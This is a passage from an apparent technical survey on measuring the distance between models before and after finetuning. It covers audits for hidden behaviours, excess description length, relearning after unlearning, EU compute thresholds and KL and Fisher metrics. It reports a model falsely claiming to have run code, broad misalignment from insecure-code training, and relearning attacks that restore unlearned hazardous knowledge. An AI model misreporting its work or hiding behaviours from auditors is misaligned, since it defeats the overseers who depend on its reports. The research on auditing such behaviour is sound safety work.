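Kane and colleagues then tested two behaviours that had arisen in ordinary released models. Gemma 3 27B can express apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation. They finetuned it, along with two 32-billion-parameter models that do not do this, on 450 distressed replies to puzzles. Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters to match the distress it showed after full training. The other two models remained below their full-training scores even at 25%.

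In another experiment, they compared distress with two habits they had no reason to think Gemma was hiding: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. This time 5% of the parameters were enough to bring out most of the distress (R = 0.89), while R was 0.00 for both control habits.

Distress appears to be the hidden behaviour in both experiments, but the share of the adapter needed to expose it differs, so an auditor could not use either 5% or 15% as a fixed threshold.

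The ratio may be part of the problem because it doesn't subtract Gemma's distress score before finetuning, which was 15. At 5%, the score rose to 35. Full training raised it to a peak of 61 after 20 steps, but it had fallen to 39 by the final step. Dividing 35 by 39 gives roughly the reported 0.89, while dividing it by the peak would give 0.57. Before any finetuning, Gemma would already have an R of 0.38 for distress, while the control habits would start at zero. Subtracting the starting score from both 35 and 39, as Kane and colleagues also do in an appendix, gives about 0.83 at 5%. The gap between distress and the control habits therefore remains, but its size depends on the calculation.

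The cleaner result comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that an automated search had found falsely claiming to have run code. Kane and colleagues compared this behaviour with lashing out and recommending hard drugs, which the search had failed to elicit in roughly a million attempts each. All three behaviours scored at most 1 out of 100 before finetuning, so the starting scores could not distort the ratio.

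| Share of adapter trained | False claims of running code | Lashing out | Recommending hard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | R = 0.64 | R = 0.00 | R = 0.00 |
| Smallest share at which a control behaviour appears | | 10% (R = 0.24) | 15% (R = 0.11) |

The order agrees with the search, but the control behaviours may instead have been harder to train in because the model had learned to avoid them. Safety training directly discourages abuse and advice to take drugs, whereas a false claim to have run code looks much like an ordinary helpful answer. A better comparison would use control behaviours that safety training discourages equally strongly, but that differ in whether the model hides them.

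Kane and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. Its error rates are unknown, and they have not compared it with other auditing methods under realistic conditions. The auditor must already suspect a behaviour and have examples of it, and nobody knows how closely those examples must match it. A positive result also doesn't show which context triggers the behaviour.

### Why an intermediate fraction works best

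The suspect and the control can differ only when training covers an intermediate number of parameters, enough to bring out a hidden behaviour but too few to teach a new one. With fewer parameters, neither model learns anything in 100 steps. If training covers all the parameters, both models learn the behaviour, and R is 1 for both by definition.

Suppose the suspect model learns the behaviour after four steps of full finetuning, and the control after 15. Suppose also that training only a fraction p of the parameters makes each step p times as effective. Then 100 steps are equivalent to one step of full finetuning when 1% of the parameters are trained, five at 5% and 100 at 100%. Neither model learns the behaviour at 1%, only the suspect does at 5%, and both do at 100%.

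In this example, limiting the number of trainable parameters matters only because it slows learning. Full finetuning for five steps would separate the two models just as well. Kane and colleagues write that models without a behaviour need "more finetuning steps (or more trainable parameters)" to learn it, which suggests that steps and trainable parameters might be interchangeable. Clymer and colleagues likewise got their best results at the fourth training step.

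### Count or length?

Limiting the number of parameters that change also limits how far the weights can move. The optimiser Adam divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so each parameter moves by about the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky put the largest possible move in one step at ten times the learning rate, with Adam's usual settings.

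With a learning rate η, a parameter can move about ηT in T steps, so the Euclidean length of a change to n parameters is at most about ηT√n. If training changes only a fraction p of them, the limit becomes ηT√(pn), which is √p times the limit for full training. This factor is 0.22 when training changes 5% of the parameters, 0.32 at 10%, and 0.5 at 25%.

For the larger models, Kane and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for 100 steps, which lets each adapter entry move by at most about 0.01. In an adapter with 100 million entries, the total change could have a length of at most about 100 if every entry were trained, and about 22 if only 5% were. These figures rest on the assumption that their audits used an optimizer similar to AdamW, a variant of Adam, which they name only for building their first test models.

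The limits apply to the adapter's entries, but the length of the weight difference depends on the product BA. The distances that training covers may also have a different ratio from the limits. In full finetuning, the loss soon falls and the gradients start to change sign, so later steps partly cancel earlier ones. When training changes fewer parameters, the loss stays high for longer, and each trained parameter may keep moving in one direction.

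A run that can change only some of the parameters also has to move the weights farther to have the same effect. Suppose an output is the sum of n parameters and has to rise by c. If all n rise equally, each rises by c/n and the length of the change is c/√n. If only a fraction p of them can change, each has to rise by c/(pn), and the length is 1/√p times as great, or 4.5 times when p is 5%. Since Adam moves each parameter at a fixed rate, the limited run would then need 20 times as many steps.

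Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, observed this in language models. They trained random subsets of the parameters in the query and value matrices of Meta's OPT models, tuning the learning rate separately for each subset size. Smaller subsets needed larger learning rates, up to 0.1, and ended farther from the original weights in Euclidean distance. Longer training could make up for a small learning rate.

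With suitable learning rates, training a very small subset of the parameters worked almost as well as full finetuning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, training 0.001% of the parameters gave an average score of 75.2 on eleven language tasks, compared with 75.8 for full finetuning. This suggests that a control model with 5% of its parameters trained at a fixed learning rate may fail to learn a behaviour because its weights have not moved far enough, even though it has plenty of trainable parameters.

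The count may still matter when there is more to learn. Most of the main experiments used only 1,000 training examples per task. With the full training set for a reading task, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 after full finetuning and 72.2 after finetuning only 0.001% of its parameters.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the learning rate along with the fraction. In the table below, each quantity is relative to an ordinary full run with the same number of steps. The last column estimates how much the first few steps change the training error. This change is proportional to both the learning rate and the number of randomly chosen parameters.

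| Run | Parameters trained | Learning rate | Limit on length | Early effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limited | 5% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Full, short move | 100% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Limited, long move | 5% | 4.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Full, slow | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher would apply all five runs to models that hide a behaviour and to matched controls. If the number of changed parameters is the deciding factor, both limited runs should separate the models and all three full runs should fail. If the length of the weight difference matters, the limited run and the full run with a short move should both succeed, while the limited run with a long move should fail. If only the speed of learning matters, the slow full run should work about as well as the ordinary limited run. The researcher would also need to measure the length of each weight difference,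 since Adam limits it only roughly.

Existing records might be enough for a partial answer, because Kane and colleagues scored the models every five steps in the AuditBench experiments. If the speed of learning explains the results, the gap after five steps of training the whole adapter should resemble the gap after 100 steps of training 5% of it.

### Which parameters to train

Two subsets of the same size can also have very different effects. *Not How Many, But Which* freezes the A matrices of a LoRA adapter and trains a fixed number of entries in B. It compares entries chosen at random with entries chosen by their gradients on a small sample of training examples. One gradient-based method favours entries whose gradients are large and have the same sign across examples.

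In supervised finetuning, the choice of which entries to train usually made little difference. Training 50,000 entries raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 53.0 to 61.6 when the entries were random and to about 62 when they were deliberately chosen. Training a full adapter raised it to 62.4.

In reinforcement learning, whether the model learned depended on which entries were trained. The same model scored 9.5% on GSM8K before training. Training 10,000 random entries raised its score to 9.8%, while training 10,000 selected entries raised it to 64.2%, slightly above the 62.8% reached with a full adapter. The difference was smaller in models that had already been instruction-tuned.

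The paper attributes this to how the slopes vary over time. In supervised finetuning, successive steps push in similar directions, so even a random subset of entries makes steady progress. In reinforcement learning on these models, successive steps are nearly unrelated, and most entries drift back and forth. Only a few entries are pushed consistently, and a random subset contains hardly any of them.

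The distance to a behaviour, measured as a count, is the size of the smallest subset of parameters that can elicit it. A random subset gives only an upper limit, which can be far too high in reinforcement learning. Someone who tried 10,000 random entries on the Qwen model could conclude that its mathematical ability could not be elicited, although a different 10,000 would have elicited it. Limited-parameter finetuning learns from written examples, so it should have less of this problem, but its random subsets may still overstate the number of parameters needed.

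### Rank and broad misalignment

Limiting the rank of a weight change could broaden its effects. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) suggests that a tightly limited adapter cannot build the specific skill of writing insecure code. It can more easily strengthen a general malicious character that the model already contains, which would also write insecure code. A larger adapter should have room to learn just the skill.

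Cundy, writing for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The models' error on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions were rare at the lowest ranks, most common near rank 50 and then rarer again at higher ranks.

The peak fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. Models that had learned the coding task better tended to answer everything with code. The evaluation excluded most such answers as incoherent, which could have changed the measured rate. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little misalignment.

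A later study, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), found that broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell as the rank rose, rather than peaking at middle ranks. In the 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed low at every rank. These results came from one run per rank at a single learning rate.

The researchers then repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. Whenever both adapters learned the task, the rank-1 adapter produced more broad misalignment, but at the lowest learning rate the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. Every rank-64 adapter fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern to how far training had progressed, which depends on both rank and learning rate, rather than to rank alone.

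Comparisons of adapter rank have the same confound as limited-parameter finetuning. Raising the rank from 2 to 512 gives an adapter 256 times as many entries, which also raises Adam's limit on the length of their combined change by a factor of 16. To isolate the effect of rank, a study would have to compare adapters of different ranks after changes of equal length, or at the same error on the training task.

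## Counting the bits, examples and compute that the change takes

Finetuning takes examples, training steps and computing power, and researchers can measure the change from one model to another by how much of any of these it required. They can also measure, in bits, how much information the training examples supplied.

### Excess description length

A model's loss on an example measures how poorly it predicted the correct answer. In bits, it is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that answer, so a probability of one half means a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter means a loss of 2 bits. The prequential description length of a dataset, or MDL, is the sum of these losses, each taken just before the model trains on that example:

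MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the loss that the finished model would still have on n new examples. The remainder is the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n × (final test loss).

Suppose a model trains on four examples with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits, which add up to 3.8 bits. If its final test loss is 0.2 bits per example, the expected total loss on four new examples is 0.8 bits, so the EDL is 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0 bits.

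The paper explains these quantities with a story in which Alice has finetuned a model and wants Bob to have an exact copy. Bob already has the original model, the training program with all its settings, and the training questions, but not the answers. Alice could send him the new weights, which might fill many gigabytes. Instead she sends the answers one at a time, using the current model to compress them, so that answers to which the model assigns high probability get short codes. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, and later answers need shorter codes as the model improves.

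In the example, the message takes 3.8 bits. Encoding four more answers of the same kind with the finished model would still take 0.8 bits, so EDL counts the other 3.0 bits as information that training has moved into the weights. Further passes over the same data add nothing to the message, because Bob already has the answers.

The message also leaves out the information that comes from choosing good examples. If Alice tried 1,024 training examples and kept the one that worked best, her choice could supply up to 10 bits that EDL does not count. This matters when a result depends on a single example.

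### Random labels and negative values

If the answers are fair coin flips, a model that starts with even odds needs 1 bit to encode each answer, and after training it still needs 1 bit for each new answer. For 100 examples, the EDL is 100 − 100 = 0, even if training has moved the weights a long way.

EDL can also be negative. The paper proves that its average is at least zero if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step makes the expected loss on new data worse. Using too high a learning rate or training for too long on a small dataset can break the second condition. A model that memorised the 100 coin flips might become overconfident and end with a test loss of 1.5 bits, which would make the EDL −50. Chance variation in a small test set can also push a single measurement slightly below zero.

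A rare behaviour contributes little to EDL on ordinary data. If finetuning saves 10 bits on one prompt in 10,000, it lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits. An auditor would therefore have to measure EDL on examples of the suspected behaviour.

### What elicitation and teaching should look like

One example can be enough to elicit an ability if training only has to select among abilities the model already has. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer takes 3 bits to encode and rules out the other seven rules. Later examples add no new information, so the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows.

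Teaching many separate facts produces a different curve. After a few examples, most new questions concern facts the model has not seen, so test loss stays high and EDL per example is low. EDL per example rises as the model covers more of the facts, peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many examples as facts, and then falls because most examples repeat facts the model already knows.

Learning an answer format can hide this pattern. A model may quickly learn to begin every reply with "The answer is", which produces a burst of EDL before it has learned any facts. The table applies the paper's formula to 100 facts, each of which adds 4 bits until the model has seen it. The elicited ability and the format each add 6 bits on the first example and nothing afterwards.

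| Training examples | EDL per example, elicited ability | EDL per example, 100 new facts | EDL per example, new facts and new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 180 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Over the first 20 examples, the values in the last column fall much as they would for an elicited ability, even though the model is learning new facts. The paper recommends counting only the loss on the answer, not on fixed wording. This separation is harder to make for many of the behaviours auditors look for. In distressed replies, for instance, the style is a large part of the behaviour.

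### Measurements in language models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when the model already had the ability, but rose at first when the model had to learn it. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to comparable performance.

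Two controlled experiments support this interpretation. In one, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring EDL on a task that required it. This made the task look like elicitation and lowered the information thresholds roughly 10 to 100 times. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and EDL fell almost to zero, so EDL was measuring something the model could learn from the data, not just the amount of training.

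The first experiment resembles an ideal audit because it compares models that differ in whether they have learned a skill. But the researchers taught that skill openly, whereas a model with a hidden behaviour may also have learned not to show it. The tasks also tested abilities rather than tendencies, so the results do not show that EDL can detect a hidden tendency.

The experiments also show that a parameter count cannot be converted into bits at a fixed rate. LoRA adapters began to do worse than full finetuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 131,072 parameters, that is about 1,300 to 13,000 bits for elicitation and more than 131,000 for teaching. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so limited storage does not seem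 to explain the lower threshold. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* leaves the reason for these thresholds open.

### The shortest program

The program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure includes some bits that EDL doesn't count. The program can use the original weights and standard software libraries without adding to its length, but it must contain any prompt, training data or adapter that it needs.

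One study found that a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the study's three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, medium-length ones contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained adapters.

Sending the training data can take far fewer bits than sending the weight difference, as in the story of Alice and Bob. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, so the weight difference takes about 3 billion bits even at 1 bit per parameter. The largest training set in the study takes about 30 million bits, a hundredth as many.

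Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo3-7B from different stages of training. A randomly initialised version never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. The version from the first, general phase of training could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. For versions from the later phases, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement.

Even if a model needs only a few bits, a few examples or a little compute to show an ability, that does not establish when it acquired the ability. The later phases of training included GSM8K's own training data, so they may have taught the model to do the task as well as making existing knowledge easier to reach. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know how the model acquired the ability, rather than just whether it has it now.

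### Counting examples

The number of training examples is easier to report than the number of bits. In 2025, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* showed that finetuning the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance. The same training produced small gains or losses in the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

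The smaller models' loss on new worked solutions fell, so they did learn to predict the text of such solutions better, but they did not become much better at solving problems. The larger model improved substantially even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so its advantage does not seem to come simply from having more parameters to train. The paper suggests that general reasoning ability may already be partly latent in larger models.

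Two audits that use the same number of examples can supply very different amounts of information. If the solutions in these 29 examples ran to 5,000 tokens each, and the model needed an average of 0.5 bits to encode each token, together they would take 72,500 bits. Twenty-nine yes-or-no answers would take only 29 bits if the model started with even odds on each.

### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Researchers test whether the knowledge is really gone by finetuning the model again and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

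These tests usually involve little training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes five passes, in batches of four, over 50 documents that the model was supposed to forget, and trains for at most 500 steps. If each document is one training example, the five passes take about 63 steps. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses 50 to 100 steps for text from books and 100 to 150 for news.

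As with limited-parameter finetuning, too large a budget would hide the difference between elicitation and teaching. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the knowledge came back after every unlearning method when the researchers trained for enough passes, so the methods differed only in how quickly it returned. The paper also reports results for reference models trained only on the material that the unlearned model was meant to keep. These models are a good control because anything they learn of the other material during the test is new to them.

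The choice of training data can show whether relearning is elicitation. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, in one case by finetuning on just five examples. A small number of examples could restore much of the lost knowledge, although some unlearning methods resisted this better than others. Training on one subject also restored knowledge of the other, but training on unrelated text did not restore the lost knowledge. Biology examples can hardly have taught the models cybersecurity, so much of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

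*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared an unlearning method with a modified version of it, at points where the models had almost identical accuracy on the forgotten material. After the same relearning test, models from the modified version consistently recovered less.

Rankings of unlearning methods can depend on how the test is run. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the strongest attack trained on a mixture of forgotten and retained material. One unlearning method allowed the least recovery under this attack in every setting, but the ranking of methods was less stable when the attack trained on only one kind of material. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tests a single budget and claims only that its ranking holds at that budget.

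Step counts are hard to compare across studies because batch sizes and learning rates differ. A hundred steps cover 400 examples in batches of four and 6,400 in batches of 64, and the learning rate affects how far the weights move at each step.

### Compute as a legal yardstick

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another firm's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute.

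When a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original training used, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Both figures depend on other thresholds that the AI Act and the guidelines use to classify models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the Act's 2023 compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

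The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly and to use a large amount of data. The amount of data matters because providers have copyright duties and must publish a summary of their training content. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and that its approach may change.

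Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, full finetuning would have to process about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. If each example had 250 tokens, one pass would process 1.5 million tokens, or about one three-millionth of the threshold. A company could also exceed the threshold with little effect on the model's behaviour by training further on data that the model already predicts well.

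In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose either testing the two models' behaviour directly or using proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute and data. Experiments would first need to establish how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour. The researchers knew of no technique that could put an upper limit in advance on how much a given amount of finetuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

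### Costs belong to routes

None of these quantities is a metric on the weights, partly because they are not symmetric. A one-line program can set all 8 billion parameters of a model to zero, but at 16 bits per parameter, a program that restores them without access to another copy may need close to 128 billion bits.

These measures also depend on how training reached the new model. In the four-example case, a lower learning rate might give first-pass losses of 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 bits, for a total of 6.5. If further passes bring the final test loss down to the same 0.2 bits, the EDL is 5.7 instead of 3.0, although the finished model predicts equally well. Compute has the same problem, since a training run that returns to its starting weights has still used compute.

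Taking the minimum over all routes would remove some of this dependence. The least compute needed to get from one model to another satisfies the triangle inequality, because a route through a third model is one of the options. It is still not symmetric, and nobody can search every route.

Even so, the amount of data and compute that a particular route takes may be exactly what an auditor needs to know. Someone who downloads a model's weights to misuse it will probably have a standard optimiser, a modest dataset and limited computing power. If 50 documents and 63 training steps restore dangerous knowledge, the model is easy to misuse, whether or not another route would take less.

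An auditor who wants to know whether a model was hiding a behaviour has to compare the bits, examples or compute that finetuning needs to produce the behaviour in that model and in a control. Using the same examples, optimiser and number of steps for both models removes some differences between the finetuning runs, but not all. Kim's experiments showed that models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same finetuning because their weights are scaled differently. A learning rate that suits the suspect model may therefore be too low for the control and make the behaviour look harder to teach than it is. The auditor can reduce this risk by trying several learning rates on each model and comparing the smallest amounts that produce the behaviour.

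## Distance between output distributions

A distance between outputs compares how two models respond to the same prompts, regardless of how their weights differ. Language models suit this comparison because they compute a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can detect that a reply has become twice as likely without sampling it.

### KL divergence over a set of prompts

The usual measure is KL divergence, averaged over a set of prompts:

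D(θ₀, θ₁) = average over prompts x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p₁(·|x)),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the original and finetuned models give to each reply. Suppose a test has two yes-or-no prompts. The original model says yes to each with probability 0.5, and the finetuned model says yes with probability 0.5 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The divergence is 0 on the first prompt and 0.51 on the second, so the average is about 0.26 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and equals 1.44 bits.)

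The divergence between two models over a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies that the first model writes. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most models across 48 finetuning settings ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the original, or 2 to 30 nats over a 100-token reply. Beyond 0.3 nats per token, the models' helpfulness scores collapsed.

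The order of the models in the KL divergence matters most when finetuning adds a new behaviour. Suppose the original model gives a certain reply once in a billion tries and the finetuned model gives it once in a hundred. The divergence is only 0.01 nats with the original first (forward KL), because the original almost never gives that reply. It is 0.15 nats with the finetuned model first (reverse KL).

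### True metrics related to KL

Three related measures are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. For probabilities p and q over the same replies, they are:

- total variation: ½ Σ|p − q|
- Hellinger distance: √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²)
- the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence: √(½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m)), where m is the average of p and q.

Between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, the total variation distance is 0.40, and the Hellinger distance and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (in nats) are both 0.32. Averaging any of these three distances over prompts gives a pseudo-metric on the weights.

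Total variation is the easiest to interpret. If it is 0.02 on a prompt, the two models' pass rates on any pass-or-fail test of a single reply differ by at most two percentage points. For small changes, the other two are both close to half the square root of the KL divergence, so the choice among these three hardly matters. It matters for large changes, because total variation and Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit. If one model always gives a reply that the other gives once in 485 million tries, the KL divergence is 20 nats when the first model is the first argument.

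Total variation is never more than √(KL/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use it to limit how much a model's score on a task can change:

change in score ≤ B × √(H × K/2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H the maximum number of tokens in a reply and K the average divergence per token on that task. With scores from 0 to 1 and 100-token replies, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token limits the change to 0.1. At 0.02 nats per token, the low end of the range for ordinary finetunes, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

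### The Fisher matrix

For a small change to the weights, one can calculate the KL divergence without running the finetuned model. Let K(Δ) be the divergence between the original model and the same model after a weight change Δ. K is zero when Δ is zero and is never negative, so zero is its minimum and its slope there is zero. The first term that remains in its expansion is the quadratic one:

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

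To find F, take a single parameter and write p′ and p″ for the first and second derivatives of an output's probability. The second derivative of −log p is (p′/p)² − p″/p. Averaging over outputs multiplies each by its probability p, so the last term becomes the sum of p″ over all outputs. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. What is left is the average of (p′/p)², the squared slope of the log-probability. With many parameters, the same steps give the Fisher matrix

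F = average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ,

where ∇log p lists the slopes of the log-probability along every parameter. The average runs over prompts and over outputs that the original model would give.

For a coin whose only parameter is its probability of heads, p, the slope of the log-probability is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails. Averaging the squared slopes over the two outcomes gives F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, F is 4, so a shift of 0.01 gives ½ × 4 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats, close to the exact value of 0.00020004. At p = 0.9, F is 11.1, and the same shift gives 0.00056 nats, nearly three times as much. The approximation fails for large moves. From 0.5 to 0.9 it gives 0.32 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.51.

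### Directions with no length

Some changes to the weights have zero length under the Fisher matrix. Suppose the small network from earlier returns a normal distribution centred on w₁w₂x with a variance of 1. At (2, 3) and x = 1, the output has slopes of 3 and 2 along the two weights, so

½ΔᵀFΔ = ½(3Δ₁ + 2Δ₂)².

A step of (0.02, 0.03) has a length of 0.0072 nats by this formula. A step of (0.02, −0.03) has the same Euclidean length, but the formula gives zero because the step is tangent to the curve of equivalent settings where w₁w₂ = 6. It moves the centre only from 6 to 5.9994.

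Symmetry is one cause, and the choice of test prompts is another, because the Fisher matrix F depends on the prompts as well as the weights. In the toy model that hides a harmful behaviour, small changes to the weights affect the output only when the trigger is present. If the test prompts lack the trigger, F is therefore all zeros for both the hiding model and the control. With the trigger present, the hiding model's output has slopes of 0.5, 1 and −1 along v, w and b, while the control's has slopes of 0.5, 0 and 0.

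A small prompt set also leaves most dimensions of weight space with zero length. Each yes-or-no prompt raises the rank of F by at most one, so 1,000 prompts give nonzero length to at most 1,000 of a model's 8 billion dimensions.

### Why the length survives a change of coordinates

We could instead describe the coin by its log-odds, w = log(p/(1 − p)). The Fisher matrix is then p(1 − p), or 0.25 for a fair coin. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.51 moves w from 0 to 0.04, and ½ × 0.25 × 0.04² is again 0.0002 nats.

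Kristiadi and colleagues showed that any metric gives consistent lengths if the researcher converts it along with the coordinates. Recalculating the Fisher matrix from the output probabilities in the new coordinates gives the converted matrix, so no separate conversion is needed. Using the Fisher matrix also removes the problem of scale. When the toy model's w and b are ten times larger and its v ten times smaller, the slopes change by the inverse factors, so corresponding moves keep the same Fisher length.

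Another reason to prefer the Fisher metric is that, by Chentsov's theorem, it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information (Picozzi, 2026, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*). An auditor still has to choose which prompts to average over.

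### Approximating the Fisher matrix at scale

The full matrix for a large model is too big to store. The substitute that needs the least storage keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, and sums ½F_kkΔ_k². This treats every parameter as independent, so a step with zero length under the full matrix can have a positive length under the diagonal. For the small network, the diagonal entries are 9 and 4, so the step (0.02, −0.03) has a length of 0.0036 nats instead of zero.

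A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps more of F's structure. It treats layers as independent and describes each layer's block of F with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs. For a 4096 × 4096 layer, the two matrices together have about 34 million entries, while the full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

An auditor who already has a particular Δ can compute ΔᵀFΔ without building F, because it equals the average of (Δ·∇log p)². The auditor samples outputs from the original model, calculates the gradient for each one, takes its dot product with Δ, and averages the squares. Many researchers instead use the gradients from training, which depend on the correct answers in the data rather than on the model's own outputs. Dhawan and colleagues warn that the resulting "empirical Fisher" has a weaker theoretical basis and can behave differently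 from F.

The quadratic formula's accuracy depends on how far the model moves. Picozzi tested it on small changes to the activations of 11 language models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Finetuning makes a much larger change, and it alters weights instead of activations. When Dhawan and colleagues used the formula to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks, even the exact second-order version could perform poorly. An auditor who has both models can avoid the approximation by comparing their outputs on the same prompts.

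### Weight distance and function distance during training

Before large language models, researchers already had reason to doubt that distance between weights and distance between outputs move together. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, tracked both while training a small image classifier. They measured function distance as the root-mean-square difference between the networks' output probabilities on the same images.

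Early in training, a given change in the weights tended to produce a large change in the function. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell, and settled at about the time the error on new images stopped improving. For most of training, the passes over the data that moved the weights farther generally changed the function less. The two measures agreed more closely on distance from the starting point, where both rose together, although not at a constant rate.

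In another experiment, three networks were trained from different random starting weights. Their weights began far apart and moved farther apart during training. The functions they computed began almost identical and followed nearly the same path before separating late in training.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred images were enough to estimate a function distance to within a few percent. A sample this small works when the difference is spread over many inputs, as it was in their classifier.

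### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues made the strongest case that output distance tracks an important change in behaviour, which is how much a finetuned model forgets. The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting. The best predictor they found was forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts.

To test many candidates with little compute, they used a small network trained to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They finetuned it to identify digits only as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so many different output distributions can score perfectly. They measured how much the network forgot about clothing and fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from each candidate. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

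| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, new task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted length of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (sum of absolute changes) | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The low value for the Fisher-weighted length is surprising, because this length approximates a KL divergence on the old task's inputs. Finetuning may have moved the weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

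Supervised finetuning on labels calculated to reach perfect accuracy with the least KL from the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the size of the output change matters more than the training method. The relationship between KL and forgetting was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

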